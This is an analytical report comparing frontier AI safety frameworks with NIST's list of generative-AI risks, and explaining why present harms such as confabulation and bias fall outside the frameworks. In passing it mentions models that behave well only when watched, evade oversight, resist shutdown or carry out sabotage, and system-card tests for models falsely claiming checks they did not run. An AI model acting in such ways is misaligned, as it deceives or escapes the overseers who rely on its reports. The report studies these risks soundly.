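# Bias, privacy, confabulation, overreliance and environmental cost: the AI harms that frontier safety frameworks leave out

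## What frontier safety frameworks cover and what broader risk lists add

A frontier safety framework is a public document in which an AI company says which capabilities would lead it to hold back its most capable ("frontier") models or put special safeguards around them. These documents deal almost entirely with catastrophes, such as biological weapons, large cyberattacks and AI systems that escape human control. Much broader lists of AI risks also include five present harms, meaning harms of any size that already arise from the ordinary development and use of AI: discrimination, loss of privacy, confabulation (a model stating false things with confidence), overreliance (trusting or depending on an AI system more than it merits) and environmental damage.

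### How a frontier safety framework works

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of frontier safety frameworks in 2023. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was the first company to publish one; the version history of its Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2026) begins on September 19 of that year. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, published its own in late 2023, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. The practice spread after an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, where sixteen companies agreed to publish such frameworks. Four more companies joined them later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve frameworks published by December 2025, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA.

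Most frameworks center on a conditional promise that if a model can do X, the company will have safeguard Y in place. The company first works out a threat model, a plausible path by which an AI system could lead to a disaster. It then sets a capability threshold, the point at which a model could make that disaster meaningfully more likely, and tests its models against it. Ideally the tests draw out everything a model can do, since a weak test would make a dangerous model look safe. If a model crosses the threshold, the company protects its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and controls how people use it, for example through filters and monitoring. METR found that nine of the twelve frameworks include conditions under which the company would not release a model at all, and eight include conditions under which it would stop developing one.

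OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, sets two capability levels for biological and chemical threats. A model reaches the first, High, if it can give novices (people with only a basic technical background in the relevant field) meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 could offer. OpenAI must then tighten security and have safeguards against misuse in place before it releases the model outside the company. A model reaches the second, Critical, if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could carry out the whole process itself once connected to the right equipment. OpenAI must then halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

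Such thresholds can change what a company does. In August 2026, OpenAI had early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. This evidence and an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face led OpenAI to slow down. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold. On September 1, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to meet the threshold and needed stronger safeguards.

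The "then" half of the promise is less binding than it sounds. Anthropic's original policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place in time, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI. The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), keeps capability thresholds but separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from a more demanding set of recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone. It argues that if careful developers stop while careless ones carry on, the world may end up less safe. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also leaves room for judgment. When deciding whether the remaining risk of misuse is acceptable, Google may consider whether other publicly available models are just as capable and have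 few protections.

The subjects of the thresholds vary less from company to company. METR found that the three most common were help with biological weapons, cyberattack, and the automation of AI research, which could speed up AI progress beyond what people can oversee. Some companies also test for models that could copy themselves and keep themselves running, could manipulate people on a large scale, or behave well only while someone is watching.

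This report focuses on the frameworks of four developers. OpenAI tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In August it announced that it would revise its framework, but the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model it released in November, still has those three headings. Anthropic has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, for automated research, and for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, meaning systems that have wide access to sensitive assets and could carry out sabotage, deliberately or not. Google DeepMind covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, cyberattack, harmful manipulation, and a combined category for machine-learning research and misalignment. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* covers chemical and biological weapons, cybersecurity, and loss of control. The frameworks address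 harm on a very large scale. For example, Anthropic's threshold for new chemical and biological weapons is meant for events at least as bad as COVID-19.

### The Generative AI Profile

In July 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops measurements and standards, published a much wider list of risks in *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile*. Autio, Schwartz and colleagues wrote it in response to an executive order by President Biden, with input from a public working group. The Profile describes each risk and suggests actions to manage it. It accompanies a general guide to managing AI risk that NIST issued in January 2023. Both documents are voluntary, and the Profile sets no threshold at which an organisation must stop work.

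The Profile lists twelve risks alphabetically, not by importance. The frameworks also cover two of them, CBRN weapons and information security, which includes AI-assisted hacking. Five others concern dangerous or hateful content, the spread of false information, intellectual property, obscene and abusive imagery, and hidden flaws that can enter an AI product through outside suppliers' parts and data. The remaining five cover bias, privacy, confabulation, overreliance and environmental cost.

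**Confabulation**, in NIST's definition, is "the production of confidently stated but erroneous or false content" that may mislead users. The term also covers answers that stray from the material the user supplied or contradict what the model wrote earlier in the same exchange. NIST attributes confabulation to the way language models predict the next word from patterns in their training data, which can produce sentences that are likely but false. A hospital might use a model to summarise a patient's records, and an error in the summary could lead the doctor to the wrong diagnosis. Most people call this hallucination, but some who commented on the NIST draft disliked that word because it attributes a human trait to a machine.

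**Data privacy** refers to the effects of leaking sensitive personal data (such as health, location or biometric records), using or disclosing it without authorization, or linking anonymous data back to a person. A model may reproduce personal details from its training data, or infer details that were never in it by combining information from different sources. For example, a chatbot could use a few scattered posts to infer that someone has an illness they have told nobody about. A wrong inference can also cause harm if an employer or insurer acts on it.

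**Environmental impacts** are the effects of the heavy computing used to train and run generative models, including damage to ecosystems. NIST cites an estimate that training a single large language model can emit as much carbon as 300 return flights from San Francisco to New York. Everyday use adds to those emissions, by amounts that depend on the task. In one comparison that NIST cites, generating text, such as a summary, took more energy than classifying it. Having a model summarise an email therefore tends to use more energy than having one sort the email into a folder.

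**Harmful bias or homogenization** covers models that amplify existing social prejudices, work less well for some groups or languages than for others, or produce outputs that are too uniform (homogenization). A familiar example of bias is an image generator that shows too few women and people from racial minorities when a user asks for pictures of chief executives, doctors or judges. Homogenization can do harm when many employers screen job applicants with the same model, because one flaw in it can lead them all to reject the same person. Measuring bias requires a difficult choice of baseline, because a gap between groups is a harm only in comparison with something. To address this, NIST chose examples in which a person ends up worse off than they would have been without an AI system.

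**Human-AI configuration** is NIST's term for the ways people and AI systems can be badly matched. These include overreliance, automation bias (deferring too much to a machine), treating the system as if it were human, and becoming emotionally entangled with it. NIST also includes the opposite of overreliance, in which experts distrust a useful system and lose its benefits. An office worker who stops checking a chatbot's figures because the last twenty were right is over-relying on it. A lonely person who comes to depend on a chatbot for company is over-relying on it in a different way. NIST notes that automation bias makes confabulation and bias worse, since a false or slanted answer does more damage when nobody questions it.

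In 2024, NIST could not say how much damage some of the five harms do in total, which is a separate question from whether they happen. It called the overall effect of confabulation difficult to estimate and found no agreed method for estimating the environmental impact of generative AI.

### The two lists side by side

The table below compares the twelve risks with the four current frameworks. "Covered" means a framework has a threshold for the severe form of the risk. "Partly" means it addresses only part of the risk, and "absent" means no threshold or required safeguard is aimed at the risk.

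| Risk in NIST's Profile | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN information or capabilities | Partly (chemical, biological) | Partly (chemical, biological) | Covered | Partly (chemical, biological) |
| Confabulation | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Dangerous, violent or hateful content | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Data privacy | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
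| Environmental impacts | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Harmful bias or homogenization | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Human-AI configuration | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Information integrity | Absent | Absent | Partly (harmful manipulation) | Absent |
| Information security | Covered | Partly (theft of model weights) | Covered | Covered |
| Intellectual property | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
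| Obscene, degrading or abusive content | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Value chain and component integration | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |

Nine of the twelve rows are empty for all four companies, including the rows for all five present harms. OpenAI lists nuclear and radiological threats as a research area, a step below the three categories it tracks. The 2025 version of Anthropic's framework that METR examined included cyberattack as a domain, but the 2026 version has no separate threshold for it. Cohere and NVIDIA have wider frameworks, both of which include discrimination.

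A few passages in the frameworks relate to these harms but don't cover them. Meta promises to publish a description of how it wants its models to behave, including honesty, and to report how well they follow it. This may bear on confabulation, but no release decision depends on a set level of accuracy. Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI applies to systems that people rely on heavily, but it addresses the danger that such a system might commit sabotage. Reliance matters there only because it would give the system the opportunity.

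NIST's list of twelve risks, in turn, omits automated AI research and loss of control, which appear in some form in all four frameworks. This is because NIST limited the Profile to risks that already had an empirical basis in 2024 and left out speculative ones that might come with more advanced systems. It did include CBRN weapons, but reported research in which language models gave minimal help with planning a biological attack beyond what a search engine could. The developers start instead from what could happen, and OpenAI notes in its framework that some dangers may call for significant safeguards even though the harm has never occurred.

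## How the inclusion criteria keep these harms out

Before a company sets thresholds and safeguards for a risk, it has to decide whether the risk belongs in its framework. Some developers have published the conditions they use to decide, known as inclusion criteria. OpenAI's list is the longest, and it excludes any risk that fails even one of them.

### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI starts from a capability (something a model can do) and considers the harm it could lead to. The capability becomes a "Tracked Category", with thresholds and required safeguards, if the risk has these five properties:

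1. Plausible: there is an identifiable chain of causes by which frontier AI could lead to severe harm.
2. Measurable: OpenAI can find or build tests of a model's abilities that closely track its potential to cause that harm.
3. Severe: the harm would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars.
4. Net new: nobody could bring about the same outcome, at that scale or cost or with so little expertise, using existing tools (such as those of 2021) and no frontier AI.
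5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people would feel the severe harm at once, or nothing feasible could be done to prevent it once the outcome had occurred.

A familiar harm can meet the fourth criterion, that a harm be new, if AI makes it much cheaper to cause or more common. Cyberattacks are decades old, but OpenAI's High threshold for cybersecurity covers a model that removes the bottlenecks to carrying them out on a larger scale. This matters because most of the five present harms are also old problems on a new scale.

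The second criterion can exclude even enormous risks. A nuclear weapon would meet the severity threshold, yet in April 2025 OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological capabilities from its tracked categories to a lower tier called "Research Categories", partly because it could not fully study nuclear weapons development without access to classified information. The lower tier is for capabilities that fail the criteria but could still contribute to severe harm. OpenAI promises to work on better threat models and tests for them.

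OpenAI acknowledges that its severity bar is high. It says that its wider safety work covers many smaller harms, and that it set a high bar to give the worst risks attention in proportion to their size.

### Other developers' criteria

OpenAI based its criteria partly on an earlier list from Meta, which required a risk to be plausible, catastrophic, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. Meta kept all four criteria in its 2026 framework. The framework has no separate criterion for measurability, but a risk counts as plausible only if Meta can define a scenario that it can simulate. Meta concedes that some catastrophic harms may not meet the criteria because they "unfold gradually" or can be partly remedied. It calls these harms serious and leaves them to other safety processes.

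The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members in 2025 were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes four features of the risks that belong in a framework:

- Heightened marginal risk: the model adds danger beyond what people could already do with existing tools such as search engines.
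- Severity and scale: many people could suffer severe harm, or the economic damage could reach tens of billions of dollars.
- Credibility: there is a believable path to extreme harm, even if it is unlikely to happen.
- Velocity and irreversibility: the harm could be immediate or impossible to undo, with too little warning for developers to respond.

The Forum's version is looser than OpenAI's. The Forum calls frameworks "especially valuable" for risks that share these features but does not require all four, and measurability is not one of them.

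Google identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could cause severe harm, instead of using a checklist of this kind. It then sets "Critical Capability Levels" at the minimum abilities a model would need to cause it. In April 2026 it added a lower tier, "Tracked Capability Levels", for harm that is significant but not severe. In *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*, Rijo (2026) counted five critical levels and only two tracked ones. The tracked levels concern CBRN weapons and models that might evade human oversight. Google therefore lowered its severity threshold without adding any of the five present harms.

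OpenAI also sets a second, lower threshold in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it published in May 2026 to explain how it complies with new laws in California and the European Union. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) called the older Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. The table compares the sizes of harm the documents cover.

| Document | Size of harm |
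|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Includes more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion of damage or losses, from a single incident |
| Frontier Model Forum | Severe harm to many people, or tens of billions of dollars of damage |
| Meta | "Large scale, devastating, and potentially irreversible" effects, with no figure |
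| Google | "Severe" harm, or "significant" harm for the two tracked levels, with no figures |
| Anthropic | For new chemical and biological weapons, events at least as bad as COVID-19 |

OpenAI's two dollar thresholds for harm differ by a factor of more than a hundred. The document with the lower threshold covers cyberattack, CBRN weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control, but none of the five present harms, so their size alone can't explain why they are missing.

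### The five harms against the five criteria

OpenAI's framework does not assess the present harms one by one, so the verdicts below are the author's inferences from the wording of its criteria. "Only in total" means the harm reaches the severity bar only if one adds up its effects on a very large number of people.

| Harm | Plausible | Measurable | Severe | Net new | Instantaneous or irremediable |
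|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Yes | Partly | Only in total | Mostly no | No |
| Privacy loss | Yes | Partly | Rarely | Partly | Partly |
| Confabulation | Yes | Partly | Only in total | Mostly no | Mostly no |
| Overreliance | Yes | Weakly | Only in total | Arguably | Mostly no |
| Environmental damage | Not through a capability | Not by a capability test | Only in total | No | Partly |

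Discrimination fits poorly with the criteria that a harm be new and happen quickly. Employers and landlords discriminated long before AI, as did older software. The best argument for calling AI discrimination new is homogenization, since a flaw in a hiring model that many employers use could shut people out of a whole industry, which no single prejudiced manager could do. Even so, the rejections would build up over months, and employers could fix the model and reconsider the people it had turned down.

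Privacy loss comes closer to meeting the fifth criterion, because nobody can make a leaked medical record secret again. Severity is the bigger obstacle, because OpenAI counts deaths, grave injuries and economic damage. Exposing someone's illness therefore matters only if it leads to one of those, though most people would call the exposure itself a harm. Most would say the same of the insult of being treated as inferior because of one's race, which OpenAI does not count however many people suffer it.

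Confabulation fits the criteria poorly for a different reason. Capability thresholds are based on the assumption that a model becomes more dangerous as it becomes more capable, but confabulation is a kind of error that a more capable model may make less often. Developers can measure how often a model gives false answers, but working out how many of those answers injure someone is much harder. Doctors could also reach a wrong diagnosis without AI. Confabulation could cause a sudden disaster, for example if power grid operators acted on a false reading, but most of the damage is likely to come from scattered mistakes.

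The strongest case for calling any of these harms net new is overreliance. No tool in 2021 could hold fluent, personal conversations with hundreds of millions of people at very little cost, and the criterion allows for novelty in scale and cost. Overreliance is also the hardest of these harms to test for before release. Whether someone becomes dependent on a chatbot is influenced by their circumstances and months of use as well as by the model, and a short test captures little of that.

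Environmental damage barely fits the criteria and falls outside the framework, however large it is, because it doesn't come from anything a model can do. Two models with the same abilities can use very different amounts of electricity, and a data center's emissions don't depend on whether the model is writing poems or malware. Engineers can measure the electricity precisely, but OpenAI's second criterion is about tests of capability. The damage might meet part of the fifth criterion, since much of the carbon dioxide released today will stay in the atmosphere for centuries.

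### When small harms add up

How to count harms that are rare for each user but affect a huge number of users is a difficult problem for these criteria. Suppose that a chatbot has 1.2 billion weekly users, and that each week it contributes to one grave injury for every ten million of them. A user might follow false medical advice, for instance, or a person in crisis might rely on the chatbot instead of getting help. These rates are invented, but they show how the total grows:

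1,200,000,000 ÷ 10,000,000 = 120 grave injuries a week

120 × 52 = 6,240 grave injuries a year

About 6,200 injuries a year meets the "thousands of people" threshold in OpenAI's definition of severe harm, which has no time limit. The total would pass 2,000 in about four months. If a model caused that many injuries in one afternoon, it would clearly be the kind of event the framework exists to prevent, but injuries spread over a year probably fail the fifth criterion because OpenAI would have time to notice the problem and change the model.

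The result depends on what counts as "the outcome" in that criterion. Each injury may be immediate and permanent, but it is not severe enough on its own. The total is neither immediate nor inevitable, because later injuries can be prevented. A widespread but scattered harm can therefore be excluded on either reading. The same issue arises earlier in the Frontier Governance Framework, because its figures of 50 deaths and $1 billion apply to a single incident.

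Tests before release would probably miss such a harm. If each user has ten conversations a week, the rate is one grave injury per 100 million conversations, and a company that tested the model in a million realistic conversations would have about a 1% chance of seeing one. The harm could also be hard to see after release. If 2,000 people in the same population would have suffered similar injuries each week anyway, the chatbot would have raised the number by 6%, and it would take good data to distinguish that increase from the effects of other causes. Weapons capabilities are easier to test for, because an evaluator can ask directly for the dangerous help and see how good it is.

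Meta's framework does add up small harms in one of its catastrophic outcomes, which is large-scale casualties or significant financial loss from fraud, extortion and scams. In Meta's scenario, AI finds victims, wins their trust and moves the stolen money, perhaps through tens of thousands of fake accounts. Each victim loses their own savings, and these losses would add up to a catastrophe over time. This differs from confabulation because criminals deliberately use AI to do something they could not otherwise afford to do on that scale, but deliberate misuse is not one of Meta's four criteria.

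Some philosophers think gradual harms could lead to a far larger disaster. Atoosa Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025) contrasts "decisive" risks, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent system, with "accumulative" ones, in which many smaller harms weaken economic and political institutions over time and make one another worse. Eventually a shock that a healthier society would have survived causes a collapse. Kasirzadeh's example combines manipulation, security threats, surveillance, loss of trust, economic disruption and violations of rights.

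The five present harms could contribute to such a process. Confabulation could fill public information with errors while overreliance leaves fewer people checking it, so that during an epidemic people can't tell which warnings to believe. If Kasirzadeh is right, the fifth criterion has a serious gap, because the final collapse would be sudden and irreversible even though every step towards it would have looked slow and fixable.

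One reply is that slow harms leave time to respond. Meta relies on something like this when it handles gradual catastrophes through its other processes, and the Forum reserves frameworks for risks that may not leave developers time to react. This is a good reason to handle slow harms differently, but only if someone is measuring them and has the power to act. In the example above, thousands of people could be hurt before anyone noticed a pattern.

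A stronger reply is that accumulative risk comes from many models together. If dozens of AI products are wearing down public trust, holding back the next one may change very little, and no test of that model would show how close society was to collapse. This suggests that a threshold for releasing a single model is the wrong tool for much of the problem, although it leaves open who should deal with the combined risk. Developers face a similar difficulty with catastrophic risks. The Frontier Model Forum warns of "risk creep", where each company compares its model with the latest rivals and accepts a small increase in danger, and these increases add up to a large one.

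The path from chatbot errors to social collapse has many uncertain steps, so a skeptic could also say that it is too speculative to meet the plausibility criterion. But developers have accepted uncertain paths elsewhere. OpenAI tracks AI self-improvement because faster AI progress could have "hard-to-predict severely harmful consequences". Meta looks for failures of human oversight and assumes that catastrophe would eventually follow, without trying to list the catastrophes that a loss of control could cause or say when they would happen. These may be sensible precautions, but they make it harder for either company to reject accumulative risk just because nobody can describe the final disaster in detail.

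### How two companies treated persuasion

The criteria leave a lot of room for judgment, as the case of persuasion shows. OpenAI's first framework, from late 2023, treated persuasion as a tracked risk. Its most serious level was for a model that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. In April 2025, OpenAI removed the category, saying that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion" and that many of them need society-wide solutions. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI assigned these risks instead to its rules for model behavior, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse.

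OpenAI did not say which of the five criteria persuasion failed. Speed is the most likely, since propaganda usually works over weeks or years. Measurement could also be a problem, because a model's effect on opinion in an experiment may not match its effect in an election. But neither explains why OpenAI didn't make persuasion a research category, a tier it created for capabilities that fail the criteria but could still contribute to severe harm. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz called OpenAI's argument "entirely unpersuasive". He agreed that persuasion needs a response from society but thought this did not excuse OpenAI from preparing for it.

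Five months later, Google moved in the opposite direction by adding a critical level for "harmful manipulation", announced in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025). The level applies to models that people could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behavior in high-stakes situations, where severe harm could reasonably be expected to result. A company representative told Axios that Google DeepMind was tracking the capability and had developed new tests for it (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025).

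Google includes manipulation in its framework, even though it says manipulation tends to do harm more slowly than the other misuse risks there and thinks society may be able to defend itself. It uses these points to argue against very costly security measures for models that reach the manipulation threshold. It labels that threshold exploratory and says research on the severe form of the risk is at an early stage.

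Google has also made some progress on measuring manipulation. In a study published in March, Google DeepMind (2026) recorded people's attitudes, then randomly assigned them to a comparison group without AI or to one of two kinds of conversation with a model. The researchers explicitly steered the model towards manipulation in only one of the two. They then measured attitudes again and looked at what participants did. The study covered both efficacy (how well manipulation worked) and propensity (how readily the model attempted it). It shows that manipulation can be tested, although such an experiment can't show what would happen in a whole country.

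By May 2026, harmful manipulation was back in one OpenAI document, the company's framework for legal compliance. The framework lists it as a risk that includes election interference and campaigns to manipulate public opinion. Unlike the other three risks, it has no capability tiers. OpenAI says its approach is still exploratory and that monitoring a model after release may work better than testing it beforehand.

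Neither company's decision was plainly wrong under its own rules. OpenAI has a speed criterion and Google doesn't, so the two could agree on every fact about persuasion and still reach different answers. Failure to meet the criteria only partly explains why a harm is left out, because companies choose the criteria and can change them. But Google's decision doesn't automatically extend to the present harms, because its threshold concerns people who deliberately misuse a model to manipulate others. It would still exclude a lonely user who grows dependent on an ordinary chatbot, since no attacker is involved.

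### The Forum's reasons for a narrow scope

The Frontier Model Forum gives three main reasons for limiting frameworks to extreme risks.

The first is that effort should be proportionate. Companies have limited resources, and sorting risks by severity lets them match their effort to each risk's likelihood and impact. The Forum points out that the nuclear, financial and national security sectors also separate manageable risks from those that need exceptional precautions. For instance, the UK's National Risk Register classes an event as catastrophic if it kills more than 1,000 people or causes tens of billions of pounds of damage.

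This is a good reason to have a special procedure for catastrophes, but it doesn't show that slower harms deserve less effort overall. A disaster with a 1% chance each year of killing 100,000 people would have an expected toll of 1,000 deaths a year, fewer than the 6,200 grave injuries in the chatbot example. If it could kill ten million, the expected toll would be 100,000 a year and the comparison would reverse. Disasters on that scale may also be impossible to recover from, which justifies extra caution. Proportionality can therefore justify putting more effort into either kind of harm, depending on the estimates, and the Forum admits that estimates of extreme AI risk are mostly qualitative.

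Proportionality supports using different tools for different harms. Stopping a model's release makes sense when one misuse could kill thousands of people, but it makes less sense for an error that the company could fix the following week, especially if the model is also helping millions of users. The company might reasonably put just as much work into fixing such an error without threatening to cancel the release.

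The Forum's second reason is that frontier AI creates risks with no precedent. Ordinary risk management relies on lessons from past accidents, but developers also have to prepare for dangers that have not appeared yet. This reason fits loss of control well, and it helps to explain why the frameworks leave out discrimination and privacy loss, which organisations have long experience of managing. But the boundary is inconsistent, because frameworks include CBRN and cyber threats, which the Forum itself notes have historical precedents, and omit emotional dependence on fluent chatbots, which has very little precedent.

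The third reason is that governments around the world generally recognise the extreme risks, and international laws and norms already cover some of them. Cultures may view other AI risks differently. This argument is strongest for discrimination, because people disagree about what fair treatment is and which differences between groups are unjust. A company that blocked a model's release over a contested definition of fairness would be imposing that definition on everyone.

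It works less well for the other harms. A false entry in a patient's medical record is false in every country, and a ton of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate wherever a data center emits it. Agreement is also incomplete on the risks that frameworks do cover. Meta notes that experts differ considerably over how and when AI capabilities will develop. The Forum says that threats from autonomous AI "lack established assessment frameworks", yet lists them among the three areas of emerging consensus.

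## Where developers say these harms are handled instead

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all say they address risks outside their frontier safety frameworks through other measures. They mostly cite ordinary product safety practices: rules for customers, training models to behave as intended, tests before launch and fixes afterwards. These practices come with far fewer public promises than the frameworks do about what would stop a release.

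### The sentences that point elsewhere

Anthropic is the most specific about where it handles other harms. It says that catastrophic risks are not the only ones it considers important, and that its Usage Policy and societal impacts research "address other concerns". It uses "catastrophic" to mean the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". It wants its framework to focus on those, and it will use separate documents for any legal duties that go further.

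OpenAI says in a footnote to its definition of severe harm that its "safety stack", meaning all its layers of protection, covers "a broad spectrum of risks, including many with harms below this severity". Google says its framework complements its "AI responsibility and safety practices", which address other risks in line with its AI Principles, a public statement of the company's aims. Meta refers to "wider AI governance practices" that cover a broader set of risks.

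None of these sentences mentions discrimination, privacy, confabulation, overreliance or environmental damage, so readers have to guess which practice is meant for which harm. Even Anthropic's sentence leaves gaps. Its usage policy restricts what customers do, and its societal impacts research studies how AI affects people, but neither obviously addresses false answers to innocent questions or the electricity used in training.

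Google deems a model's risk acceptable for release if the model has reached none of the capability levels in its safety framework. That judgment covers only the severe and significant risks in the framework, so a model that treats job applicants unfairly could still pass. Google adds that other considerations may lead it to protect a model more strictly than the framework requires, and whether an unfair model reaches the public therefore depends on them.

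### How the substitutes work

Developers rely mainly on six kinds of document. The table describes the usual arrangement for each, though companies vary.

| Document | What triggers it | Who decides | What the public sees | Can a bad result delay a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usage policy | A customer's use of a model | The developer's enforcement staff | The rules | No, because it governs use after release |
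| Behavior specification | The training of a model | The developer | The specification, and sometimes tests of how well a model follows it | If the developer chooses |
| System card | The release of a model | The developer, which picks the tests and judges the results | Tests, results and safeguards | Yes for a framework's thresholds, otherwise if the developer chooses |
| Privacy policy | The collection or use of personal data | The company, within the law | What data the company collects and why | Not by itself, though a regulator may step in |
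| Responsible AI report | Usually the end of a year | The company | A general account of its policies and reviews | No |
| Sustainability report | Usually the end of a year | The company | Energy, water and emissions, mostly as company-wide totals | No |

To enforce a usage policy, a company has to notice when someone breaks it. OpenAI lists classifiers (automated filters that flag suspicious content), human review and investigations among the tools it uses after a launch. For chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic recommends that a developer be able to make a strong case that people can't reliably get around such measures. That standard applies to catastrophic misuse, and a company can enforce the rest of its usage policy less strictly.

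This kind of enforcement works best against deliberate misuse. If a landlord asks a chatbot to write an advertisement that excludes a religious group, the request itself is evidence. But an employer who asks a model to rank 200 job applications may not be breaking any rule. If the ranking is biased, the developer probably won't see it in any one conversation, and the employer may not know either.

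A behavior specification describes how a developer wants its models to act. Anthropic calls its version a constitution, and OpenAI calls its version the Model Spec. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026) explains that more capable models need judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. Honesty applies directly to confabulation, and human agency and care apply to overreliance. A specification can do little about environmental damage, which doesn't depend on how a model behaves.

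OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows how OpenAI applies the Model Spec's principles on how models should behave with teenagers. OpenAI turns these principles into more detailed safety policies, which are stricter for under-18s in areas such as emotional reliance, and trains the model to follow them. It trained Astra not to engage in romantic roleplay with users believed to be under 18, or to offer itself to them as a substitute for real relationships. Astra should not encourage users of any age to become dependent on it. OpenAI then tests the model on difficult conversations and adds protections outside the model, such as break reminders and parental controls.

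This process can reduce a harm considerably without ever requiring the company to make a yes-or-no decision. A model may follow its specification in most conversations and fail to in a few. OpenAI says it runs some of these tests without the product's other safeguards to make sure the model's own behavior meets "our safety bar". This suggests a bad enough result could delay a launch, but OpenAI reports the results without saying what the bar is.

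Anthropic plans to collect records of all its critical AI development work and use AI to search them for problems, including training data or methods that conflict with its constitution. Outsiders would find it easier to use the reports Meta has promised on how well its models follow their specification.

Meta also has the clearest pre-launch check for ordinary risks. It says that every new launch across the company must go through a risk review, in which staff show that they have reduced the risks sufficiently and verify that the protections are in place. A privacy flaw could therefore delay a new product even if it had nothing to do with weapons or loss of control. But Meta gives no measure of "sufficiently", so outsiders can't tell how demanding the review is or which flaws would delay a launch.

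The two annual reports in the table instead let investors, journalists and regulators see how a company is doing overall, and public embarrassment may push it to improve. But the models may have been in use for months by the time a report covering them appears. Customers also can't use a company-wide electricity figure to work out which of two models uses less.

### Which of the harms OpenAI tests

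A system card reports both the tests for a framework's thresholds and the tests for ordinary failures. OpenAI published the card for GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. The table below covers its chapters on ordinary model behavior, including model safety, health, hallucinations, alignment (whether a model does what people intend) and monitorability (how well people can follow its reasoning).

| Harm | Tested? | What OpenAI examines |
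|---|---|---|
| Confabulation | Yes | Factual errors, and false statements by the model about its own work |
| Overreliance | Partly | Emotional reliance, with separate tests for under-18s |
| Privacy loss | Partly | Whether the model discloses data without permission while carrying out tasks |
| Discrimination | No dedicated section | |
| Environmental damage | No dedicated section | |

For factual errors, OpenAI takes ChatGPT conversations in which users reported a mistake, removes identifying details and tests the new model on them. It checks the model's answers for any error and for the specific one the user reported. This is a sensible way to find hard cases, but it only includes mistakes that someone noticed. It would probably miss errors that fooled the user, which do the most damage to people who trust a chatbot too much.

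Other tests measure whether the model is honest about its own work. In one, OpenAI gives the model a task that normally requires a web search, disables the search tool and records whether the model admits that it couldn't search. Another covers false reports during coding, such as when the model claims to have checked something it didn't.

The tests of overreliance deal mainly with its emotional form. OpenAI runs long conversations between the model and simulated users, in which each reply can change what happens next, and counts how many of the model's messages comply with its policies. This is more realistic than judging one reply to a fixed script, but it doesn't measure whether people stop checking a chatbot's work, because that depends on what the people do.

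The privacy test has a similar limit. OpenAI puts Astra in realistic workplace software, including email and messaging, with confusing permissions and ambiguous instructions, and records whether it sends data where it shouldn't. This matters as more people let AI systems act for them, but a model could pass and still reveal or infer personal details in an ordinary conversation. OpenAI also filters its training data to reduce personal information, but filtering doesn't measure how much remains.

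OpenAI includes hate as a category in its tests of requests with images, but NIST counts hateful content as a separate risk from discrimination. A model could refuse every hateful request and still give slightly lower scores to applications from people with foreign-sounding names.

OpenAI's next system cards included many of the same tests. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), published on October 7, has sections on hallucinations, mental health and users under 18. So does the *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which introduced GPT-6.1 Terra on October 26. So OpenAI now routinely tests for confabulation and emotional dependence, even though its framework includes neither harm.

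### How the two approaches compare

The clearest difference is what a company has promised to do after a bad result. OpenAI has promised to hold back a model that reaches its High threshold until the model has adequate safeguards. That promise leaves room for judgment, and companies can loosen such promises, as Anthropic has. Still, anyone can read OpenAI's rule and ask whether the company followed it.

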